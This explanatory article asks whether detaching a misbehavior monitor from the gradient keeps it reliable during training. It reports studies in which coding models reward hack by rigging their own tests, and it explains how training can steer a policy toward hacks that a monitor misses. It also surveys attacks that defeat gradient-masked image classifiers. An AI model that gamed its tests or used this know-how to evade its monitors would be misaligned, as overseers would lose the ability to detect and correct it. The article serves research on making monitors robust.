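# Does keeping a monitor out of the gradient protect it from optimization pressure?

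## What a monitor is and how it can influence training

In AI safety, a monitor is a detector for misbehavior by an AI system. It takes in the system's answers, its written reasoning, or the numbers inside its network, and returns a score for misbehavior. Developers run monitors on models in public use and on models still in training. When training optimizes a measure, that measure tends to stop measuring what it did before. Developers often try to prevent this by keeping the monitor out of the gradient, the signal a training program uses to adjust a model. How much this protects the monitor depends on what else they do with its score.

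The running example here is a coding model that tampers with its own tests. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, medium and hard programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests would check its solution. If the model's answer included its own run_tests function, a flaw in the grading program let that version replace the real one, so the model could write tests that any code would pass. A correct solution earned 3.5 points, 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a wrong solution with rigged tests earned the same. Nobody prompted the model to cheat, yet in all ten runs without a monitor, rigged answers came to outnumber correct ones. Earning a high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

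The model being trained is called the policy. It can be seen as a probability distribution over what it writes, so for any given problem it has some chance of producing an honest attempt and some chance of producing a rigged one. The reward is the number that the grading program gives each answer. Reinforcement learning is a loop in which the policy writes answers, the program scores them, and an update to the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Wong and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 16 problems at every step and ran 400 steps, so each policy wrote about 100,000 answers. Before training, the model solved only about a fifth of these problems. Most honest answers therefore failed early on, so an answer that happened to rig the tests scored higher than they did, and the next update made rigging a little more common.

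Two types of monitor are in wide use, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes both. A judge is a language model instructed to look for misbehavior in text. Wong and colleagues used a judge much larger than the policy, gave it a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the run_tests flaw, and had it grade each answer from 0 to 10. Judges often also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but Wong and colleagues trained their policy without one, so their judge received only the answers. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Wong and colleagues' coding probe was trained on examples of deception unrelated to programming problems, and it returned a score between 0 and 1.

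### Recall and false alarms

Judges and probes both return a number, so someone must choose a threshold above which the monitor flags a response. At that threshold, recall is the share of misbehaving responses the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest responses it flags.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, give clear counts from a similar setting, in which a larger coding model had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat its test program. Their monitor reads activations. They trained it on activations recorded before the reinforcement learning, while the original model processed synthetic examples of cheating and of honest work. However, they looked at the cheating model's outputs when they set the alarm threshold. They then ran the monitor on 553 of the cheating model's responses.

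| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 278 | 0 | 278 |
| Honest | 14 | 261 | 275 |

Recall is 278 out of 278 (100 percent), and the false-positive rate is 14 out of 275 (about 5 percent). Both figures depend on how the responses were labeled. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used fixed rules that searched the final answer for exploit code, but a separate language model found exploit-related reasoning in ten of the fourteen flagged responses that these rules had labeled "honest". In one of them, the reasoning had settled on a cheat, but the response ended before any code.

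Loosening a monitor's threshold raises both its recall and its false-positive rate. At a strict threshold, the deception probe of Wong and colleagues caught 13 percent of hacks and flagged under 1 percent of honest answers. At a looser threshold it caught 51 percent of hacks and flagged about 10 percent of honest answers, and at the loosest it caught 88 percent and flagged 40 percent. A recall figure is nearly useless without the false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall.

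Overall accuracy is a worse guide than recall or the false-positive rate because it depends heavily on how common the misbehavior is. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Ustaomeroglu and Qu studied cheated in 5 of 1,995 responses. A monitor that never flagged anything would have been more than 99 percent accurate, with a recall of zero. A monitor with perfect recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate would have caught all five cheats but also raised about a hundred false alarms. After training, the rule-based checker flagged 970 responses to the same problems, so a monitor with those same rates would have been very useful.

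### Five roles for a monitor

Suppose the monitor fires on an answer that rigs run_tests. What happens next is up to the developers, and they have roughly five options.

Developers can let the monitor's gradient flow into the weights. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights changes a score fastest. In this arrangement, called a direct loss penalty, developers add the monitor's score to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The training program then calculates back through the monitor to find which adjustment to the policy would lower the score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that what this adds is a change in the score of a fixed response. The rigged answer can stay the same, word for word, while the activations behind it shift until the probe no longer fires. Neel Nanda (2026)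 writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that this gives the model "strong gradient signals on how to break" the monitor.

Developers can put the monitor's score in the reward without sending any gradient through the monitor. The training program then subtracts a penalty when the monitor fires. *hacktrace* (2026) has a simple version for coding models, in which the reward is one point for passing the visible tests minus a multiple of the monitor's score. In the run_tests case, a penalty as large as the reward for passing cuts a flagged rigged answer from 3.5 points to 0.5, while a rigged answer that the monitor misses keeps its 3.5. The update rule, called the policy gradient, uses these totals only as weights on whole answers, but this still makes the missed rigged answers more common.

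Screening is milder because the developers drop flagged answers from training, so the policy learns neither to produce them nor to avoid them. Any rigged answer that gets past the monitor still earns full reward, and the policy learns from it. Some developers screen later, filtering one model's finished answers before they train another model on them.

A fourth option is validation, in which the developers use the monitor only to accept or reject a finished model. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, describes a pure form of validation in which developers train a model, test it once at the end, discard it if it fails, and start again with a different training method. No weight update depends on the monitor, but its result determines which model they keep.

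Finally, the developers can use a held-out monitor, which they run while building the model without letting its verdicts influence training or the choice of model. Nanda compares this to a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep away from a model so that they can grade it fairly later. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that after training against a detector, developers should expect behavior that looks good to that detector, whether or not it is good. A clean result is then very little evidence of good behavior, because a badly behaved model would probably have produced one too.

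### No gradient and no influence

Keeping the monitor out of the gradient rules out the direct loss penalty and nothing else.

| Role | Gradient passes through the monitor | Verdicts affect which model results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty in the reward | No | Yes |
| Screening | No | Yes |
| Validation | No | Yes |
| Held-out monitor | No | No |

When a developer says that a monitor stayed out of the gradient, this can mean either that the monitor returned no gradient or that it had no influence on which model came out of training. People who want to trust the monitor afterward usually care about influence, but the evidence they get is usually about gradients, because gradients are easy to check. Cutting the gradient path through a probe takes one standard operation in the training code, called detaching.

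The narrow claim that no gradient flowed through the monitor is even less informative when the monitor is a judge. A judge that reads finished text gives the same text the same score whatever the policy's weights are, so there is no gradient path through it to block. The claim is therefore true of nearly every judge, including one that was used to penalize the policy 100,000 times.

The narrow claim is meaningful for a probe, and the evidence so far suggests that keeping the probe out of the gradient helps protect it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained policies with the same monitor in two roles, then fed the 278 known hacking responses through the trained models. The monitor flagged none of them after 720 steps in any of the three runs where it had acted as a direct loss penalty, but it still flagged nearly all of them where its score had only entered the reward. The zero somewhat overstates the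 damage, because the monitor in the direct-penalty runs still ranked hacking passages above honest ones almost perfectly, but the scores had fallen below the old threshold. Fel and colleagues likewise found the original probe "largely reliable" in the runs they evaluated with no gradient through its score.

If a detached probe reads the policy's own activations, its input still changes with every update, whatever the cause of the update. A reward that includes the probe's score can also teach the policy to evade the probe. Monitor evasion is learned behavior that lowers a monitor's accuracy while the misbehavior continues, and that definition does not require a gradient through the monitor. Nanda wrote in 2026 that he did not know how much harder a probe is to break without a gradient through it.

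The broad claim, that the monitor had no influence, is much harder to establish because developers can act on what the monitor reports. Suppose an engineer sees the monitor flag rigged tests, changes the mix of training problems and restarts the run. No gradient passed through the monitor and no penalty entered the reward, but the engineer trained the next model differently because of what the monitor reported. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* calls this iterating against a detector, as distinct from training against it. Developers iterate in this way all the time, often for excellent reasons. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access to the model and used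 what it had learned to build new evaluations, so its observations shaped later development with no gradient involved. Influence can also be accidental, for instance when a leftover line of reward code still uses the monitor's score.

The Yes and No entries in the table hide differences in degree. A monitor in the reward contributes to each of the roughly 100,000 scores in a run like those of Wong and colleagues, whereas a monitor in validation contributes one verdict per finished model. Optimization pressure is any process that makes a model more likely to be kept or reinforced when it scores well on a measure. Both uses of a monitor apply it, but the monitor in the reward applies far more. The bottom row may also be too simple. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough stand-ins for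 good behavior. If a held-out monitor tends to make the same mistakes as one of those stand-ins, training can make it less effective even if nobody has ever consulted it.

### Recall on real misbehavior

Someone who relies on a monitor needs to know whether its recall on real misbehavior holds up after training. Recall here means the share of test-rigging answers from the trained policy that the monitor flags. Neither claim about the monitor's role settles this.

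The number of alarms can't show whether training has weakened a monitor, because alarms fall both when the policy stops cheating and when the monitor stops detecting the cheating. In one set of three direct-penalty runs by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, hacking stayed near zero in two runs and rose in the third. After all three, the monitor did not flag the known hacking responses.

Recall on examples prepared in advance can also be misleading. Wong and colleagues also trained a policy to write short biographies under a reward that favored detail, and the policy learned to pad them with invented facts. Their probe caught 68 percent of such cases in its prepared data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu acknowledge a related limit of their replay test. It shows that a monitor still detects old cheating when the new model processes the text, but the new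 model may cheat differently.

The errors to worry about are mostly misses, where the monitor fails to flag a real hack. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) tested judges that read the reasoning of models trained on faulty rewards. Those models hacked at least 59 percent of the time on coding tasks and at least 93 percent on two other kinds of task, and the judges' errors were mainly misses. A false alarm at least leads someone to look at the response, but a miss looks the same as an honest answer in the monitor's log, so a developer who wants to know the recall has to find the real hacks another way.

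## Why a score can steer a model without a gradient

A monitor that returns only a number can still lose most of its recall during training because of how reinforcement learning turns rewards into weight updates.

### Two terms in the policy gradient

For a single programming problem, the policy gives answer y with probability π(y) and receives reward R(y), with any penalty already subtracted. The policy's average reward is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all possible answers, and each training step is meant to change the weights slightly in the direction that raises this sum fastest.

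If the monitor is a probe on the policy's own activations, changing the weights alters both factors. Each answer becomes more or less likely, and its reward also changes, because the same text now produces different activations and so a different probe score. The product rule of calculus gives one sum for each effect, where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights:

∇(average reward) = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R(y)

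No computer can run through every possible answer, so the training program has to estimate these sums from answers the policy actually writes. That requires a factor of π(y) in each sum. The sum containing ∇R already has one. The other gets one from the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. Writing E for an average over the policy's own answers, the result is:

∇(average reward) = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this result for any program that mixes random sampling with differentiable steps. Specialists call E[R ∇log π] the score-function term and E[∇R] the pathwise term. "Text term" and "activation term" are easier names here because "score" already has another meaning.

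The text term, E[R ∇log π], changes what the policy writes. For each sampled answer, ∇log π is the direction in the weights that makes that answer more likely, and R is a number that sets how far to move in that direction. The training program needs only the value of R, which a person could supply by pressing a button. As Schulman and colleagues point out, the method works even when the score jumps abruptly, as a yes-or-no flag does.

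The activation term, E[∇R], holds the text fixed and pushes on the activations behind it. Only the probe contributes to this term, because the tests give the same result for the same code. If the probe is a weighted sum of the activations with fixed weights, the term pushes the activations of every sampled answer directly against the pattern the probe detects.

Detaching the monitor makes the training program treat R as a constant, which sets ∇R to zero and removes the activation term. The text term doesn't change, and its R still includes the monitor's penalty. For a judge, the activation term was already zero.

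The text term can shift a policy from hacks the monitor catches to hacks it misses, as a small batch shows. Training programs usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the batch average, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a problem. A correct solution or a successful hack earns 1, but a penalty of 1 cancels the reward of any hack the monitor flags. Three honest attempts pass and six fail, while the monitor flags six hacks and misses one. The average reward is 4/16, or 0.25. The missed hack is 0.75 above average, so the update makes it more likely. The flagged hacks are 0.25 below average and become less likely. The nine honest attempts average 0.33, only slightly above the baseline.

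### What detaching does protect against

The activation term gives training a computed direction for lowering the probe's score. With only the text term, the policy has to write a low-scoring hack by chance before an update can reinforce it. The gradient estimate is also noisier. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of the text term often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables, and a long answer contains many sampled words. Detaching the probe therefore makes evasion slower and less certain, but more sampling can gradually reduce this benefit.

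The detached and full updates can point in different directions, so the detached one is not just a weaker version of the full one. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, gives an example outside safety. A small model assigns probabilities to several options, picks one, and gets a reward for how accurate its stated probability p was: 1 − (1 − p)² if the option was right and 1 − p² if it was wrong. Suppose the right option has probability 0.5 and two wrong options have 0.4 and 0.1. The model gets 0.75 for picking the right option, and 0.84 or 0.99 for picking a wrong one. With the reward detached, the update makes the right option less likely and gives the biggest boost per sample to the least likely wrong one. In one of Yuan's runs, this cut accuracy from 64 percent to 11 percent on questions with an ordered scale of answers. Training on the same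 score with its gradient intact avoided the collapse.

Some developers want both terms. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to grade text, with a reward that depends on the grade the model predicts. It uses the text term to improve the model's reasoning and the other term to correct the predicted grade directly. A developer who wants a probe to keep working through training would want to remove that direct correction.

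Detaching does not freeze the activations, because the same weights produce both the policy's answers and the activations that the probe reads. Some of the resulting change comes only from the policy writing different answers, which doesn't harm the probe. The greater concern is that the same hack may come to produce different activations. Suppose the hacks that the probe misses tend to come from internal states where the pattern it detects is weak. Making those hacks more likely could then weaken the pattern generally, including on hacks that the probe used to catch. More hacks would then receive full reward in the next batch.

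The two-term formula allows this effect, called representation drift, but doesn't show that it will happen, or how fast. Representation drift is the change in a probe's score on the same text when the trained model's activations replace the original model's. Wong and colleagues found it in runs where the probe's only role was to add a penalty to the reward, and it appeared after the policy had already learned to write hacks that the original probe missed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, by contrast, found that their detached monitor still flagged nearly all of the old hacks.

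### Three behaviors under one penalty

Even if the activations never moved, the text term could still ruin the monitor's recall, as a toy example with three behaviors shows. Before training, 60 percent of the policy's answers are honest attempts, 39 percent are hacks that the monitor detects and 1 percent are hacks that it misses. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1. Honest attempts pass 35 percent of the time, so their average reward is 0.35. That pass rate is roughly the solve rate that Wong and colleagues report for the point when hacking takes off. The penalty reduces the reward for a detected hack to 0, but an undetected hack still earns 1.

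Developers usually discourage the policy from moving too far from where it started. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Writing π0 for the original policy, KL is the average of log(π/π0) over the trained policy's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the trained policy put everything on a behavior that began at 1 percent, KL would be log 100, or about 4.6 (the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat). Training then maximizes

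average reward − β · KL

where β sets the price of moving. A large β means weak optimization pressure and a small β means strong pressure.

This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Differentiate the objective with respect to the share π of one behavior, adding a constant λ to make the shares sum to one:

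R − β(log(π/π0) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π gives log π = log π0 + R/β + a constant, so

π is proportional to π0 · exp(R/β)

Each behavior's original share is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

At β = 1 the three products are 0.60·e^0.35 ≈ 0.85, 0.39·e^0 = 0.39 and 0.01·e^1 ≈ 0.03. Dividing each by their total gives shares of 67, 31 and 2 percent. At β = 0.1 the products are about 19.9, 0.39 and 220, and the undetected hack's share is 92 percent. The last column below shows the monitor's recall, which is the share of all hacks it detects.

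| β | Honest attempt | Detectable hack | Undetected hack | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 31% | 2% | 93% |
| 0.33 | 74% | 17% | 9% | 65% |
| 0.16 | 49% | 4% | 47% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.2% | 92% | 0.2% |

The monitor is identical in every row. It detects and misses the same hacks, and the activations have not changed. Recall falls from 97.5 percent to 0.2 percent only because the policy writes different answers. Alarms fall from 39 percent of answers to 0.2 percent, which would look like a great success on a dashboard.

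Weak pressure helps because the starting shares still dominate. When β is large, each share changes by approximately its starting size times the gap between its reward and the average reward, divided by β. The average reward at the start is 0.22. Honest attempts have a starting share of 0.60 and a reward 0.13 above average, so they gain in proportion to 0.60 × 0.13, or 0.078. The undetected hack has a reward 0.78 above average but a starting share of only 0.01, so it gains in proportion to 0.01 × 0.78, or 0.0078. At first, honest attempts therefore gain ten times as much share as the undetected hack. Under strong pressure, the exponential factor outweighs the starting shares, and the behavior with the highest reward becomes dominant however rare it was.

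The honest share peaks at about 74 percent, near β = 0.33. The undetected hack overtakes it when 0.01·exp(1/β) exceeds 0.60·exp(0.35/β), which happens below β = 0.65/log 60, or about 0.16. The hack's starting share appears only inside a logarithm, so a slightly better monitor would barely move this crossing point. If the undetected hack began at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the crossing point would only fall to about 0.05.

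The monitor still reduces hacking. Without it, both types of hack would earn 1, and at β = 0.33 they would together make up about 83 percent of answers instead of 26 percent. At β = 0.1 the monitor makes much less difference, with hacks making up 92 percent of answers with it and almost 100 percent without it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that as β goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the original model could produce at all. A hack to which the original policy gives zero probability stays at zero for every β. But language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so this gives a monitor little protection.

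*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure toward collapse comes from maximizing average reward itself, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. In the example, the best policy with no KL penalty writes undetected hacks every time. Wong and colleagues set their KL coefficient to 0.001. Their rewards are on a different scale and their runs stop after 400 steps, so that number can't be compared directly with the values in the table, but a penalty that small probably did little to restrain hacking.

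Stopping training early has much the same effect as a large β. Suppose each small update changes a behavior's share in proportion to that share times the gap between the behavior's reward and the average reward. After training for time t, the shares are proportional to π0·exp(t·R), which is the formula above with t in place of 1/β. A long run with no KL penalty therefore passes through every row of the table in order.

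The example favors the hack by treating "honest attempt" as a single choice whose outcome is luck. If the policy could learn which honest answers are correct, those answers would also earn 1, and the undetected hack would have no advantage. Real policies are somewhere in between, since they get better at solving problems as they train. The danger is greatest on problems that the policy can't yet solve. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that all of their unmonitored runs learned to hack on the standard problems, but only 60 percent did on an easier set.

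### Best-of-n, or optimization by sorting

A score can apply optimization pressure without any gradient. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers from a fixed model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. No weights change, yet the selected answers follow a different distribution from the answers the model generates.

If a behavior has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each answer, the chance that it appears at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 15 percent for 16 answers, 50 percent for 69 and 95 percent for 300. When the behavior has the top score, the sorter picks it every time it appears, so it appears in the same percentages of final answers.

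If the sorter is applied to the three behaviors and every honest attempt scores 0.35, it returns a detectable hack only when all n answers are detectable hacks. The probability of this is 0.39^n, which quickly becomes negligible. The honest share climbs to 94 percent at n = 5, then falls to 85 percent at n = 16 and 5 percent at n = 300. The KL-regularized policy shows the same rise and fall, but the peak is higher with sorting because sorting uses only the order of the scores and ignores the wide margin by which an undetected hack beats an honest attempt.

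Researchers usually measure the strength of best-of-n by its KL divergence from the original model, which they calculate as log n − (n−1)/n. We can derive this formula by ranking all possible answers by score and giving each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest of n random positions has density n·u^(n−1). KL is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. The result is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100. Strength grows only with the logarithm of n, so doubling the number of samples adds at most about 0.7 nats.

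For years papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two samples are the same, which is nearly true for long texts but not when a few outcomes have large probabilities. For the three behaviors at n = 300, the formula gives 4.7 nats, but the true KL between their shares before and after selection is about 4.2. Even if every output were the undetected hack, the KL would be only 4.6.

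Best-of-n is more similar to reinforcement learning than it looks. Beirami and colleagues cite later theoretical work showing that best-of-n achieves the best possible trade-off between reward and KL in the limit. Like reinforcement learning, it can also over-optimize. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes a proof that this happens at large n if the reward model has a fixed amount of error. Developers who use a monitor for validation apply the same kind of selection to whole models, though with far fewer candidates.

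### Measured curves

The rise and fall in the toy example is well documented in real models. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model is a stand-in for human judgment, much as a monitor is a stand-in for whether a model misbehaved. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

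The proxy score kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each method of optimization, with d as the square root of KL and a and b as constants that differ between the two:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The researchers chose this form after looking at data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the form than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning curve probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

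Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or damage, so a developer can't assume that a KL that was safe for one method is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning acted like stopping early, as expected from the argument about training time, and didn't improve the gold reward available at a given KL. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

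Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain why the gold reward falls instead of leveling off. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. Each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of gold reward on average, so more optimization pressure doesn't hurt. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse on the kinds of answers that optimization leads the policy to produce. Gao and colleagues think this is mostly what happened, with the policy moving toward answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. The undetected hack is a simple case, since the monitor gives its best possible score to something bad. It therefore matters which bad behaviors a monitor misses, as well as how many.

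Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve and revised the details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fit about as well, which makes the result less distinctive.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They proved, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. KL beyond that logarithm brings no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimization. They also trained proxies on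 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and optimized against them in two ways that don't update the policy's weights, best-of-n and reweighting a fixed pool of answers with the exp(R/β) formula. The predicted growth with data fitted well under both, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in some settings. In its pure form, the law implies that 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 40 percent.

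Another remedy is to retrain the proxy on fresh answers as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated, under some simplifying assumptions, that splitting a run into k rounds with a new reward model for each would add b·d·log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports experiments with the same pattern, in which retraining slowed over-optimization but each round helped less than the one before.

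The most important finding for monitors is that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set seems to be a poor guide to how it will hold up once a policy trains against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to choose the better of two stories, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the test set at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from a larger reference judge. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating on a chess-style scale peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of that judge, which was much less accurate on the test set, was at 542 at the same step. The two types of judge were also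 trained differently, and a follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive, so the results are only weak evidence against reasoning judges in particular, though they better support the point about test-set accuracy.

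## What happened to image classifiers that hid their gradients

In the late 2010s many researchers tried to protect image classifiers with methods that made the classifiers' gradients useless, though some didn't realize their methods did this. Other researchers then searched these classifiers for errors and usually found them.

The errors were adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is an ordinary photograph, and the other is an altered version that a neural network labels a yield sign. For a monitor, the equivalent is a rigged answer that it scores as honest.

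### How a gradient-based attack works

An attacker leaves the classifier's weights alone and changes the image. The gradient that matters here is therefore the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. The loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step in this form:

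next x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

Here x is the image, α is the step size, and "sign" turns each number in the gradient into +1 or −1. The projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than the attacker's budget allows.

Suppose three pixels have brightness 120, 60 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the gradient at those pixels is 0.03, −0.01 and −0.02. With a step size of 2, the attack moves them to 122, 58 and 198. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by 2 × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02), or 0.12. With a budget of 8, the pixels reach their limits of 128, 52 and 192 after four steps in the same direction, and the projection cancels any further movement that way. Mądry and colleagues used this step size and budget on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

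A change of 8 levels is hard to see, but each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and the small effects add up. If the gradient averaged only 0.001 in size, one step would raise the loss by about 6, cutting the correct label's probability by a factor of more than 400. Gomes (2022) tested an ordinary network in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. It labeled 93 percent of unaltered images correctly, but none after a PGD attack with this budget.

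### Why a useless gradient looks like robustness

Researchers usually report a defense's strength as accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them. High accuracy alone can mean either that no allowed alteration would fool the classifier or that the attack failed to find one.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a deliberately silly defense that rounds the final scores of an otherwise undefended network very finely. The predictions hardly change, so nearly every adversarial example still works. But a rounded score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can instead estimate the slope by comparing two images that are just far enough apart for their rounded scores to differ, such as 0.731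 for one and 0.726 for the other.

Papernot and colleagues called this problem gradient masking. A defense that masks gradients makes them useless to an attacker but leaves the classifier's errors in place. They showed that an attacker can instead use a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples with another model's gradients and submits them to the target. They started with 100 images of handwritten digits, had the target classifier label them, and trained a substitute model on those labels. They then altered the images in directions that changed the substitute's output, had the target label the new images, and retrained the substitute. After several rounds, they ran an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute. When the substitute was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network, classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabeled 96 and 89 percent of the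 resulting images after only 800 queries to each. With a neural network as the substitute, the rates were 87.4 and 84.5 percent. The alterations were large, up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but the attack used only labels from the target classifiers.

Papernot and colleagues then tried the transfer attack on defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's gradients very small near its training images. A direct gradient attack on the distilled network failed. The transfer attack worked at every setting they tried, because the substitute network had learned similar decision boundaries but still had usable gradients.

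They also found a case where the transfer attack failed. A network trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.3 mislabeled only about 1 percent of images under either a direct or a transfer attack at that budget. The training seems to have removed errors, at least those that these two fairly simple attacks could find. Another network, trained with a budget of 0.15, mislabeled 10 percent of images under a direct attack with a budget of 0.3 and 39 percent under a transfer attack, so much of its apparent robustness was masking.

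Detectors were also vulnerable. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) applied a related method to two defenses meant to make classifiers robust and two detectors meant to flag adversarial examples. The method worked against all four, although the attacker needed a little information about the detectors.

### Seven of nine defenses in 2018

The best-known study of the problem is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It covers nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers had argued that the defenses withstood attackers with full knowledge of the network. The study excludes two defenses with mathematical proofs and one whose developers claimed protection only against attackers without that knowledge. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. By their count, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke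 six of the seven completely and one partly.

They found three ways in which a defense's design can spoil the gradient, and proposed a method of attack for each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a non-differentiable step. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Raising it to 0.67 doesn't change the encoding, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real defense but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp that roughly follows it. They called this backward-pass differentiable approximation. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Using the ramp in the forward pass too worked much less well, because the attack then optimized against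 a different classifier.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that add randomness. One defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The defense's developers had considered an attack on a larger set of random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The averaged attack reduced the network's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network mislabeled the image ten times out of ten.

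**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defense runs a long calculation before it classifies an image. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the closest image that a separate generator network can produce, and classifies that image instead. Calculating a gradient back through every step of the search gives numbers too small or too large to be useful. Athalye and colleagues proposed avoiding the search by reparameterization, in which the attacker adjusts the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. Every candidate is then already an image the generator can produce. A perfect search would return it unchanged, so the attacker can leave the search out of the gradient calculation.

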